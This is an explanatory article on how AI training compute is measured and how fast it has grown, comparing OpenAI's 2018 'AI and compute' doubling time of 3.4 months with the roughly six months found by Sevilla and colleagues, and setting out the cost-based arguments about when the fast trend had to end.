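# How fast has AI training compute grown? From OpenAI's 2018 analysis to Epoch AI's three-era dataset

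## Training compute and how its growth is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since the early 2010s it has grown much faster than the performance of individual chips, because developers have also used more chips for each model and run them for longer. Several groups have collected compute figures for individual models, some dating back to the 1950s, and fitted growth rates to them. The two main datasets both show a slow period, in which compute doubled roughly every two years, followed by a much faster one that began around 2010 or 2012.

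The two analyses disagree about how fast training compute grew during the fast period. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time at 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, whose team became the research institute Epoch AI, put it at about six months. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold at the first rate and about 1,000-fold at the second.

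### What the number counts

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its parameters, and training means finding good values for them. The computer runs an example, such as a picture or a piece of text, through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), adjusts the parameters slightly, and moves on to more examples, often billions of them.

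Since the same steps recur for every example, anyone who knows the design of the network can count the work. In a forward pass each connection costs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because for each layer the computer needs two results, the effect of the layer's parameters on the error and the effect of its inputs, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out this reasoning. It comes to six operations per parameter per example:

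training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × examples × epochs

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. For language models, an example is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The rule is a heuristic that fails for some designs. Image networks, for instance, use the same parameter at many points in a picture, so one has to count connections instead of parameters.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the training compute of the Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models have since adopted. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 25,000 × 300,000, or about 7 × 10^18 operations. When developers do not publish enough detail for this calculation, analysts estimate compute from the chips used and the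 training time.

Training compute figures normally cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts, but they seldom report how much. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gives this lack of information as the main reason for leaving that compute out. The figures therefore understate the total compute used to develop a model, usually by an amount unknown to outsiders.

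OpenAI named better algorithms, more data, and more compute as the three drivers of AI progress. Algorithms and data are hard to put on a single scale, but compute is "unusually quantifiable", and in many areas more of it had led fairly predictably to better performance. OpenAI chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data center, because it considered that figure the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The figure is still a proxy, and OpenAI noted that important results continued to come from modest amounts of compute. Epoch AI notes that some regulatory frameworks now apply a training compute threshold of 10^23 operations.

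### FLOP and petaflop/s-days

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The mathematician Higham (2023) defines a flop as one elementary arithmetic operation. An older convention treated a multiplication followed by an addition as a single flop, and some software still counts that way, which halves the total. OpenAI and Epoch AI both count the pair as two. Neither gives extra weight to operations on more precise numbers, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

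"Flops" is also a common name for a machine's speed, the number of operations it performs per second. Writing the speed as FLOP/s distinguishes it from FLOP, the number of operations, just as "miles per hour" is distinct from "miles".

OpenAI's preferred unit combines a speed with a time, much as the kilowatt-hour does for energy. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a whole day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

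1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP,

which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. An ordinary laptop would need about a year to get through one, according to Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*. They give 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and that converts to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 drew wide attention to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), took about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's count, or 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

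### From a fitted line to a doubling time

Numbers this far apart do not fit on an ordinary chart. Training the language model Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run listed in a 2026 summary by Epoch AI. If a bar one metre tall stood for Grok 4, GPT-3's bar would be about 0.6 millimetres tall and AlexNet's about a nanometre. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of compute, so that each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude.

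A logarithmic axis has a second advantage. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year traces a straight line on it, and the steepness of the line is the growth rate. To measure the rate, analysts plot each model at its publication date and find the straight line that passes closest to the points, usually by making the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible. This is a log-linear fit. In symbols, with t in years,

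log10(compute) = a + slope × t,

where the slope is in orders of magnitude per year. Compute doubles when its logarithm rises by log10(2), about 0.301, which gives two conversions:

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / slope

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 / doubling time)

A slope of 0.6, for example, means a doubling every 6.0 months and a fourfold increase each year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Slope (orders of magnitude per year) | Time to grow tenfold | Source of the figure |
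|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5× | 1.06 | 11 months | OpenAI, largest runs, 2012 to 2018 |
| 5.7 months | about 4.3× | 0.63 | 19 months | Sevilla and colleagues, most models, 2010 to 2022 |
| 9.9 months | about 2.3× | 0.36 | 33 months | Sevilla and colleagues, unusually large models, late 2015 to 2022 |
| 21.3 months | about 1.5× | 0.17 | 5.9 years | Sevilla and colleagues, 1952 to 2010 |
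| 24 months | about 1.4× | 0.15 | 6.6 years | Moore's law in its usual form |

Converting from published doubling times is safer than converting from published slopes, which authors tend to round heavily. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year alongside a doubling time of 21.3 months, but a slope of exactly 0.2 would give about 18 months.

Moore's law, in the last row, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Writers on AI often use the term loosely for the growth of computing performance in general. It is a useful comparison here because growth well above it cannot come from ordinary chip improvement alone. The first version of OpenAI's post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law. The later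 version gives 3.4 months and two years. Both versions compare the same 300,000-fold growth in AI training compute with the growth expected from Moore's law, which is 12-fold in the first version and 7-fold in the later one.

Errors in the individual estimates can be large without changing the slope much. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for models since 2012, and Epoch AI labels its records as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the line would sit lower on the chart, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors that drift with time distort the slope more, for example if analysts underestimated recent models more than old ones.

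### How one model can bend the line

The choice of models is another matter. Suppose that a dataset holds six models, one per year. The figures are invented.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| 2013 | 4.0 × 10^17 |
| 2014 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| 2015 | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| 2016 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| 2017 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

Training compute for the first five models grows exactly fourfold per year, doubling every six months. On that trend the 2017 model would have used 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP, but it used a hundred times as much. A line fitted to all six points has a slope of 0.89, which means compute grows by a factor of 7.7 per year and doubles every 4.1 months. Including the 2017 model therefore almost doubles the fitted yearly growth factor.

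An outlier changes the slope of a fitted line more when it falls near the end of a series than near the middle. If the model that stood a hundredfold above the trend had come out in 2014, near the middle, the doubling time would have been 6.6 months, close to the trend's six. An outlier also has less effect in a longer series. If the steady fourfold annual growth had begun in 2006, with one model a year, the same outlier in 2017 would have shortened the doubling time only to 5.3 months.

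Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from May 2024, left two Go-playing systems out of its preferred fit for the largest models because they "single-handedly warp the trend". Leaving them out is a judgment, since an exceptionally large model can be seen either as a distortion or as something a study of the largest models should capture.

Analysts use the bootstrap to show how much a result depends on which models are in the sample. From a dataset of, say, 70 models, a computer draws 70 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to this new sample, records the doubling time, and repeats the process many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded doubling times is the 95% confidence interval. Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, and each time they also multiplied every compute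 estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

If the method were applied to the six invented models, about a third of the samples would leave out the 2017 model and give a doubling time of exactly six months, while most samples that included it twice would give one shorter than 4.1 months. A wide interval like this is a sign that the result depends heavily on a few points. For their 16 unusually large models, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

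Growth estimates are less certain over short periods. Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the part of that period after February 2022, it found a factor of 4.4 a year, but with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to doubling times between about 20 months and 3.4 months, so two years of data were not enough to distinguish OpenAI's rate from one close to the pace before 2010.

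A bootstrap resamples only the models already in the dataset. If the dataset overrepresents famous or expensive systems, the resamples will too, so a narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the estimate is free of this bias.

### Timeline of the analyses

- **May 2018.** OpenAI reports that compute in the largest training runs has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.
- **November 2019.** An addendum to the same OpenAI post adds older models and finds a doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012.
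- **2021.** Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counts less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021.
- **January 2022.** Lohn and Musser calculate that on the 3.4-month trend a single training run would cost more than the entire US gross domestic product by 2026.
- **February 2022.** Sevilla and colleagues find doubling times of 21.3 months before 2010 and 5.7 months after it, with 9.9 months for unusually large models from late 2015.
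- **December 2023.** Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, finds that a line with a slowdown in it fits the largest models far better than a straight one.
- **May 2024.** Epoch AI puts recent growth at 4 to 5 times a year.
- **September 2025.** Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year since 2010.
- **November 2026.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, for the largest language models since 2020.

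## OpenAI's 2018 analysis: a doubling every 3.4 months since 2012

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, researchers at OpenAI, published *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They measured this growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that learned Go entirely by playing against itself.

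Amodei and Hernandez measured compute per model because a large data center does not by itself produce a large model. A training run can use only as many chips as its algorithm can keep busy on one problem, and for years that limit was low. A laboratory that trains a thousand small networks may use as much compute as one that trains a single huge network, but it does not learn what a huge network can do. OpenAI attributed part of the growth to chips that performed more operations per second for the same price. Most of it came from researchers who repeatedly found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

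Two of the models in the analysis illustrate this. AlexNet's developers trained it in 2012 for about five and a half days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for video games. Four years later, researchers at Google ran Neural Architecture Search, a system that designs neural networks by trial and error, for 28 days on 800 GPUs. They used 400 times as many chips, each chip was 2.7 times as fast, and the run lasted five times as long. Together, these factors increased compute 5,400-fold, mostly through the number of chips.

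The claim that compute tracks capability is harder to test. OpenAI acknowledged that very large runs sometimes only exposed an algorithm's weaknesses. Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the claim was backwards. He said in Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* that researchers use whatever machines they can get, and that the chart showed only that they could get more.

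Howard's objection is about what the growth means and does not affect the estimated rate. Hernandez later told Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, that the work had shown compute was easy to measure and deserved attention, but had not settled whether it mattered more than data or algorithms. A follow-up, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, compared compute to money that needs adjusting for inflation, because a given amount could achieve more in 2019 than in 2012. It estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, needed an eighth of the compute to reach the same level a year later.

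### The fifteen results

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots 15 results. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Many are image classifiers, such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. The others include two translation systems, a speech recogniser and several game-playing programs.

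OpenAI selected these results from the top of the compute range, so the growth rate does not describe ordinary research. It listed six influential results separately because they used only modest compute. One was the Transformer, published in June 2017, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014, took almost the same amount. AlphaGo Zero, published four months after the Transformer, took about 20,000 times as much as the Transformer did.

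DQN, one of the 15, fits the criteria badly. This 2013 DeepMind program, which learned to play Atari video games, took 0.000027 petaflop/s-days to train, a two-hundredth of the compute used for AlexNet, which came out more than a year earlier. The journalist Dave Gershgorn thought this outlier was the most interesting thing on the chart. Because DQN is a very low point early in the series, it makes the fitted line steeper and shortens the doubling time.

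### Counting the operations

OpenAI used two methods. For most of the results it could count the operations directly:

compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × epochs

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, and the factor of 3 accounts for both the forward and backward passes. The number of multiply-adds can be calculated from the network's design, and papers on image classifiers often state it.

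AlexNet needs about 0.75 × 10^9 multiply-adds to process one picture. Its developers used 1.2 million pictures and went through the whole set 90 times:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 converts this to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI reports 0.0054, presumably because it started from less rounded inputs.

### Estimating from chips and training time

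Some papers do not describe the network or the training in enough detail for a count. For a "significant minority" of the results OpenAI relied on the hardware instead:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the fraction of it that a chip achieves in practice, which is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on their own experience, unless they had better information from the developers or from work at OpenAI.

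AlexNet's paper gives a training time of between five and six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. Each has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.00158 petaflop/s:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI gives this as 0.0058, about 7% more than its count of the operations. If the count is right, the two GPUs ran at about 31% of their peak speed, close to the assumed 33%.

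OpenAI published both estimates for five results.

| Result | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips and time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classification | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG | Image classification | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
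| Neural Architecture Search | Designing image classifiers | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

The two methods never differ by more than about 40%, well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for. In most cases, Amodei and Hernandez also confirmed the figures with the developers. The agreement between the methods is good evidence for the 33% assumption on GPUs, but it doesn't help decide which computations to count, since both methods include the same ones.

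### Checking the headline from its endpoints

The 3.4-month figure comes from a line fitted to all the points, but the first and last results are enough for a rough check. A 300,000-fold increase is log2(300,000), or about 18.2 doublings. AlexNet won its competition in September 2012 and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months later. Dividing 61 by 18.2 gives 3.35 months per doubling.

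AlphaGo Zero's training compute is much less certain than that of AlexNet, the other endpoint, and OpenAI's post does not show how OpenAI calculated it. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is 344,000 times AlexNet's 0.0054 and consistent with OpenAI's "more than 300,000x".

DeepMind's paper doesn't give the number of machines that played the practice games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) shows how to infer it for the shorter of the paper's two training runs, in which the program played 4.9 million games in 72 hours and took about 0.4 seconds per move. At an average of 211 moves per game, that is about 414 million seconds of play. One machine can play for only 259,200 seconds in 72 hours, so DeepMind must have used about 1,600 machines, each with four of Google's specialised AI chips. The average game length is an assumption, and converting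 chips into operations requires another assumption about how much of their capacity was used.

Even so, a large error would not change the result much. If AlphaGo Zero's true compute were three times higher, there would be 1.6 more doublings and the doubling time would be 3.1 months. If it were three times lower, the doubling time would be 3.7 months. If the estimates at both ends were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time could be as short as 2.9 months or as long as 4.1. A doubling time of six months would mean that compute had grown only about 1,150-fold, so the estimated increase would have to be 260 times too large. Estimation errors therefore cannot explain why Sevilla and colleagues later found a doubling time of about six months.

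### Two estimates that depend on judgment

OpenAI counted Neural Architecture Search as one training run of 22 petaflop/s-days, which is the total compute for 12,800 networks. The system repeatedly proposed a design, trained a network with it for 50 epochs, and used the result to improve its next proposals. Each network took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's compute.

Counting the compute used for all 12,800 trial networks can be justified, because the system learned from each one, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from every game it played, and because OpenAI regarded architecture search as one of the new ways to use many chips on one problem. But the trial networks also resemble the experiments that compute figures normally leave out, and someone interested in the size of the final model would not count them all.

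OpenAI estimated the compute for Neural Machine Translation, Google's 2016 system, from a research version because Google had not fully described the production version. The research version took nine days on 96 GPUs, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so its compute was 10 to 100 times higher, or 24 to 240 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI used the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days.

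These decisions affect the estimated doubling time. Twelve of the 15 results have published figures, eleven from OpenAI and one, for AlphaGo Zero, from Carey. A least-squares line through the twelve, using the operation count where there is one and the month each result first came out, gives a doubling every 3.3 months. Using the research version of the translation system and leaving out the architecture search lengthens that to 3.6 months, and leaving out DQN as well lengthens it to 4.0. The first digit of OpenAI's figure is therefore fairly secure, but the second depends on how one treats three of the results. In every case, growth is far faster than Moore's law.

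### Four periods of hardware

OpenAI divided the history on its chart into four periods based on the hardware researchers could use. Speeds here are in teraflop/s (10^12 operations per second).

| Period | Typical hardware | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Few researchers used GPUs | None of the charted results | Ordinary processors made runs of this size difficult |
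| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs of 1 to 2 teraflop/s | 0.001 to 0.1 | Few laboratories had the systems to train on many GPUs |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs of 5 to 10 teraflop/s | 0.1 to 10 | Adding more chips brought diminishing returns |
| 2016 to 2017 | Larger clusters, Google's specialised chips, faster connections | Up to about 1,860 | New algorithms could keep many more chips busy |

The ranges are consistent with the second estimation method. A hundred 10-teraflop/s GPUs running at 33% utilisation take about a month to perform 10 petaflop/s-days of compute.

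The diminishing returns of the third period came from data parallelism, the usual way to spread training over several chips. Each chip processes different examples, and the chips combine their results to adjust the model's parameters. With more chips, each adjustment draws on more examples and is more accurate. Beyond a certain point, the extra accuracy helps little, so doubling the number of chips no longer makes the model much better or the training run much shorter.

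OpenAI credited three techniques with raising this limit after 2016, at least for some applications. The first was training with huge batches, which use far more examples for each adjustment to the network. The second was architecture search, which trains many candidate networks in parallel. The third was expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, in which a program looks ahead to find better moves than its network would have chosen and then trains the network to imitate them. Thousands of machines can play the training games at the same time with little communication. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible public examples of this kind of parallelism and said companies might already be using it on a similar scale in their products.

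### The forecast

Amodei and Hernandez gave reasons the trend might continue. Many start-ups were developing chips specifically for AI, and some promised large efficiency gains within a year or two. Developers could also combine the new forms of parallelism, for instance by running an architecture search in which each candidate network trained on many chips.

Money did not yet seem to be a tight constraint. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Most neural network compute went to running finished models, so companies could repurpose existing chips for training or justify buying more. OpenAI still expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit their efficiency.

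OpenAI concluded that nobody should be sure the growth was about to stop. It thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, but added that past trends were not sufficient to predict how long it would last. Even so, it argued that a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability was enough reason to start addressing safety and malicious use straight away.

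OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was less guarded in testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in June 2018. He wrote in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, "We expect this trend to continue," and added that existing methods allowed for substantial increases every year for at least the next five years. Carey expected costs to end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years, and called a similar remark Brockman made at the hearing "a bold prediction".

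### The 2019 addendum: older results and two eras

In November 2019, OpenAI's Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an addendum to the analysis with results from before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues count ten older papers in the addendum, though its chart labels eleven results. The earliest is the perceptron, one of the first neural networks, which the addendum dates to 1959. Later ones include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits.

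OpenAI used the same two methods as before and, where possible, rebuilt the old models in software and had a program count the operations. Many of the papers gave few details about the computers, whose designs also varied widely. The addendum's estimates for these results are meant only to give the right order of magnitude.

Compute in the older results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 1959 to 2012 it doubled 26 or 27 times, a nearly hundred-million-fold increase. At 3.4 months per doubling, the same increase would take seven and a half years. The large errors barely affect the slower rate because the series is so long. A tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time from 24 months to about 21 or 27.

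OpenAI concluded that AI training had gone through two eras, one up to 2012 and a modern one since then. (Other analysts put the change at 2010.) OpenAI was struck by how little the trend before 2012 reflected the field's booms and "AI winters" (periods when funding and interest collapsed). However, the chart covers only systems that learn, so it omits expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which attracted much of the investment during the first era.

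The authors tentatively attributed the slow growth in compute before 2012 to researchers' limited access to compute and little willingness to spend on larger experiments. Hernandez gave a fuller account of the change in his interview with Koehler and colleagues. He said earlier learning systems had never produced results that made people want to keep investing more. AlexNet did, because it beat the older image-recognition methods by a wide margin and made commercial uses plausible. Compute could then grow faster than the number of researchers, since a new researcher needs years of study, while cloud data centers and gaming computers already contained large numbers of suitable chips.

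The addendum repeated the 3.4-month doubling time for the modern era without retesting it. Its newest result was still AlphaZero, from December 2017, so it contained no evidence about the two years before its publication. The addendum expressed great uncertainty about future growth, but said it was hard to be confident that the rapid increase would stop. It also urged policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI work were becoming too expensive for universities.

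### From 3.5 months to 3.4

OpenAI seems to have changed the doubling time from 3.5 months to 3.4 because of rounding. The original chart caption, which AI Impacts copied the day after publication, already gave 3.43 months for the fitted line. OpenAI later corrected the text, and the headline sentence now has a footnote labelled as a correction.

By then the first figures had spread. Brockman gave Congress doubling times of 3.5 months for AI training compute and 18 months for Moore's Law, and Carey used the 3.5-month figure in July 2018. *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (Hao, 2019) reported on the addendum in November 2019 and gave the corrected figure of 3.4 months.

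The change in the Moore's law doubling time, from 18 months to two years, made more difference. Training compute was doubling about five times as often as Moore's law would predict using the original figures, and seven times as often using the corrected ones, which is the source of Hao's headline. The sevenfold increase that OpenAI now gives for Moore's law over the whole period is slightly too high. At a doubling every two years, it would take about 67 months, but AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were 61 months apart, which gives a 5.8-fold increase.

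## The argument that the fast growth could not last

On OpenAI's trend, the compute for the largest training run rises tenfold in less than a year. The price of computation takes at least four years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest run rises almost as fast as its compute. Several analysts concluded that the trend would soon have to end, though they mostly accepted OpenAI's growth rate for 2012 to 2018.

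### How long anyone could pay

In July 2018 Carey calculated when the largest run would become unaffordable. The calculation depends on the cost at the time, how fast it was growing, and the most anyone would spend on a single run.

Carey used OpenAI's original 3.5-month doubling time, at which compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but more recently at a rate of only tenfold every 12 years. Cost is compute multiplied by price, so on a logarithmic scale the growth in cost is the growth in compute minus the fall in price:

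1/0.97 − 1/12 = 0.95 orders of magnitude per year

1/0.97 − 1/4 = 0.78 orders of magnitude per year

The cost therefore grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years because the calculation uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The error makes little difference because 0.97 is so close to one.

Carey settled on $10 million as the cost of AlphaGo Zero at the time, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Renting the chips at Google's public prices would have cost about $35 million too, and Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of that.

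The spending limit was based on what the richest possible buyers could spend. The US government had spent nearly 1% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) on the Manhattan Project, and 1% of GDP in 2018 was about $200 billion. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development. An increase from $10 million to $200 billion is 20,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Multiplying 4.3 by the number of years per tenfold increase gives the time left before spending reaches the limit.

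| Buyer | Most it would spend on one run | Time left from 2018, Carey's rates | Time left, corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| The US government, if specialised chips made compute 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

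Errors in the dollar figures would not change the dates much either. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $1 million instead of $10 million, every date would be little more than a year later. Carey called the results upper limits because the trend could end sooner if AI research turned out to be less economically useful. For the trend to last much more than a decade, economic output would have to start growing at least tenfold each year.

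Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took up the same question in January 2022 using cloud rental prices. They calculated that Google's TPU v3, a specialised AI processor, would take 57 hours and cost about $450 to perform one petaflop/s-day at its advertised maximum speed. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. They then compared the rising cost with that of very large public projects.

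| Comparison | Cost | When the largest run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure looks too high. Lohn and Musser put the programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, whereas Carey put all of NASA's spending at its 1966 peak at about 0.5%. With Carey's share, the Apollo figure would be about $100 billion, but the cost of the largest training run would reach that only seven months earlier than it would reach the figure based on 2.2%.

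Cheaper chips would not help much. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of the largest run would still double about every four months, and it would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. Lohn and Musser thought even a two-year doubling was optimistic. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, and much of the recent gain in speed had come from using less precise numbers.

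### Too few chips, and too much traffic between them

Besides money, Lohn and Musser considered the supply of chips. From Nvidia's sales figures, they estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every chip in every data center for three years, which is about as long as such chips last. Their estimate of the number of chips was probably much too high, since it assumed that data centers' share of Nvidia's chips equaled their share of its revenue, and data center chips cost more than most. Even ten times as many chips would have delayed the date by only a year.

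They also thought communication between chips might be the main obstacle. By 2021 the largest models no longer fitted on one processor, so developers had to split the network's layers across many processors, which spent time passing results to one another. Architecture search and self-play, which had helped make the growth of 2016 and 2017 possible, need little of this communication compared with a single large language model.

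### Faster growth and lower returns

OpenAI's finding had persuaded many people to expect very capable AI sooner. Brockman used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might be near. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If the compute behind that improvement had grown faster than they realised, then each increase in compute had achieved less than they thought, and the growth would reach its limits sooner.

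Someone who assumed that compute had only followed Moore's law would have attributed the progress between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero to about two and a half doublings. It actually took about 18, so each doubling produced roughly a seventh as much progress as that person would have thought.

Garfinkel regarded this pessimistic reading as the default and thought anyone who treated AI differently needed to explain why. His reason was that people in other fields usually interpret rapidly growing inputs this way. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while the pace of new discoveries has stayed level.

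One possible reason, which Garfinkel discussed, is that AI might become far more capable once its compute passes some threshold, such as the amount the human brain uses. Faster growth would then mean reaching the threshold sooner, whatever the returns had been so far. Carey had estimated that simulating a brain for an 18-year childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and that the trend would reach this amount within three and a half years. But the estimates behind that figure ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could argue convincingly both for a particular threshold and that reaching it would be nearly enough to make AI far more capable.

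Garfinkel's point about returns also applies in reverse. If compute grew more slowly after 2018 than OpenAI's trend implied, progress in those years took fewer doublings than a forecaster relying on the trend would have assumed, and each doubling yielded more progress. Better algorithms also contributed throughout, so compute growth alone is not enough to estimate the return on compute.

### Whether the trend had already ended by 2020

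GPT-3 came out in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If the compute of the largest run had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled nine times, a more than 500-fold increase. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than double AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. No larger run had become public by early 2021. Critics of the trend could therefore point out that compute had doubled less than once in about three years, after doubling around ten times in the three years before.

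The extent of the halt depends on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is uncertain by a factor of two or three. Sevilla and colleagues say GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the figures above give a ratio of almost 2. If AlphaGo Zero took twice the estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days, GPT-3 used no more compute than it did, and the record had not grown. If AlphaGo Zero took a third of the estimate, GPT-3 used nearly six times as much, and the record had doubled about once a year.

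However, no plausible correction to the AlphaGo Zero estimate would restore the 3.4-month doubling trend. The estimate would have to fall to about 6 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of OpenAI's figure for Neural Architecture Search a year earlier. The evidence that growth slowed after AlphaGo Zero is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it stopped completely.

Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. But they also calculated that a model on that trend would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day GPT-3 came out, while GPT-3 used about 3,600. Later in the same paper, they cited this shortfall as a sign that growth might already be slowing.

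The two statements are less contradictory than they look, because compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 5.5 in only about eight months. The trendline also runs far below AlphaGo Zero. Extending it back from 20,000 petaflop/s-days at the same rate gives about 34 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero took more than 50 times as much. GPT-3 would therefore have needed 5.5 times as much compute to reach the trendline, but about 300 times as much to reach a trend that starts from AlphaGo Zero.

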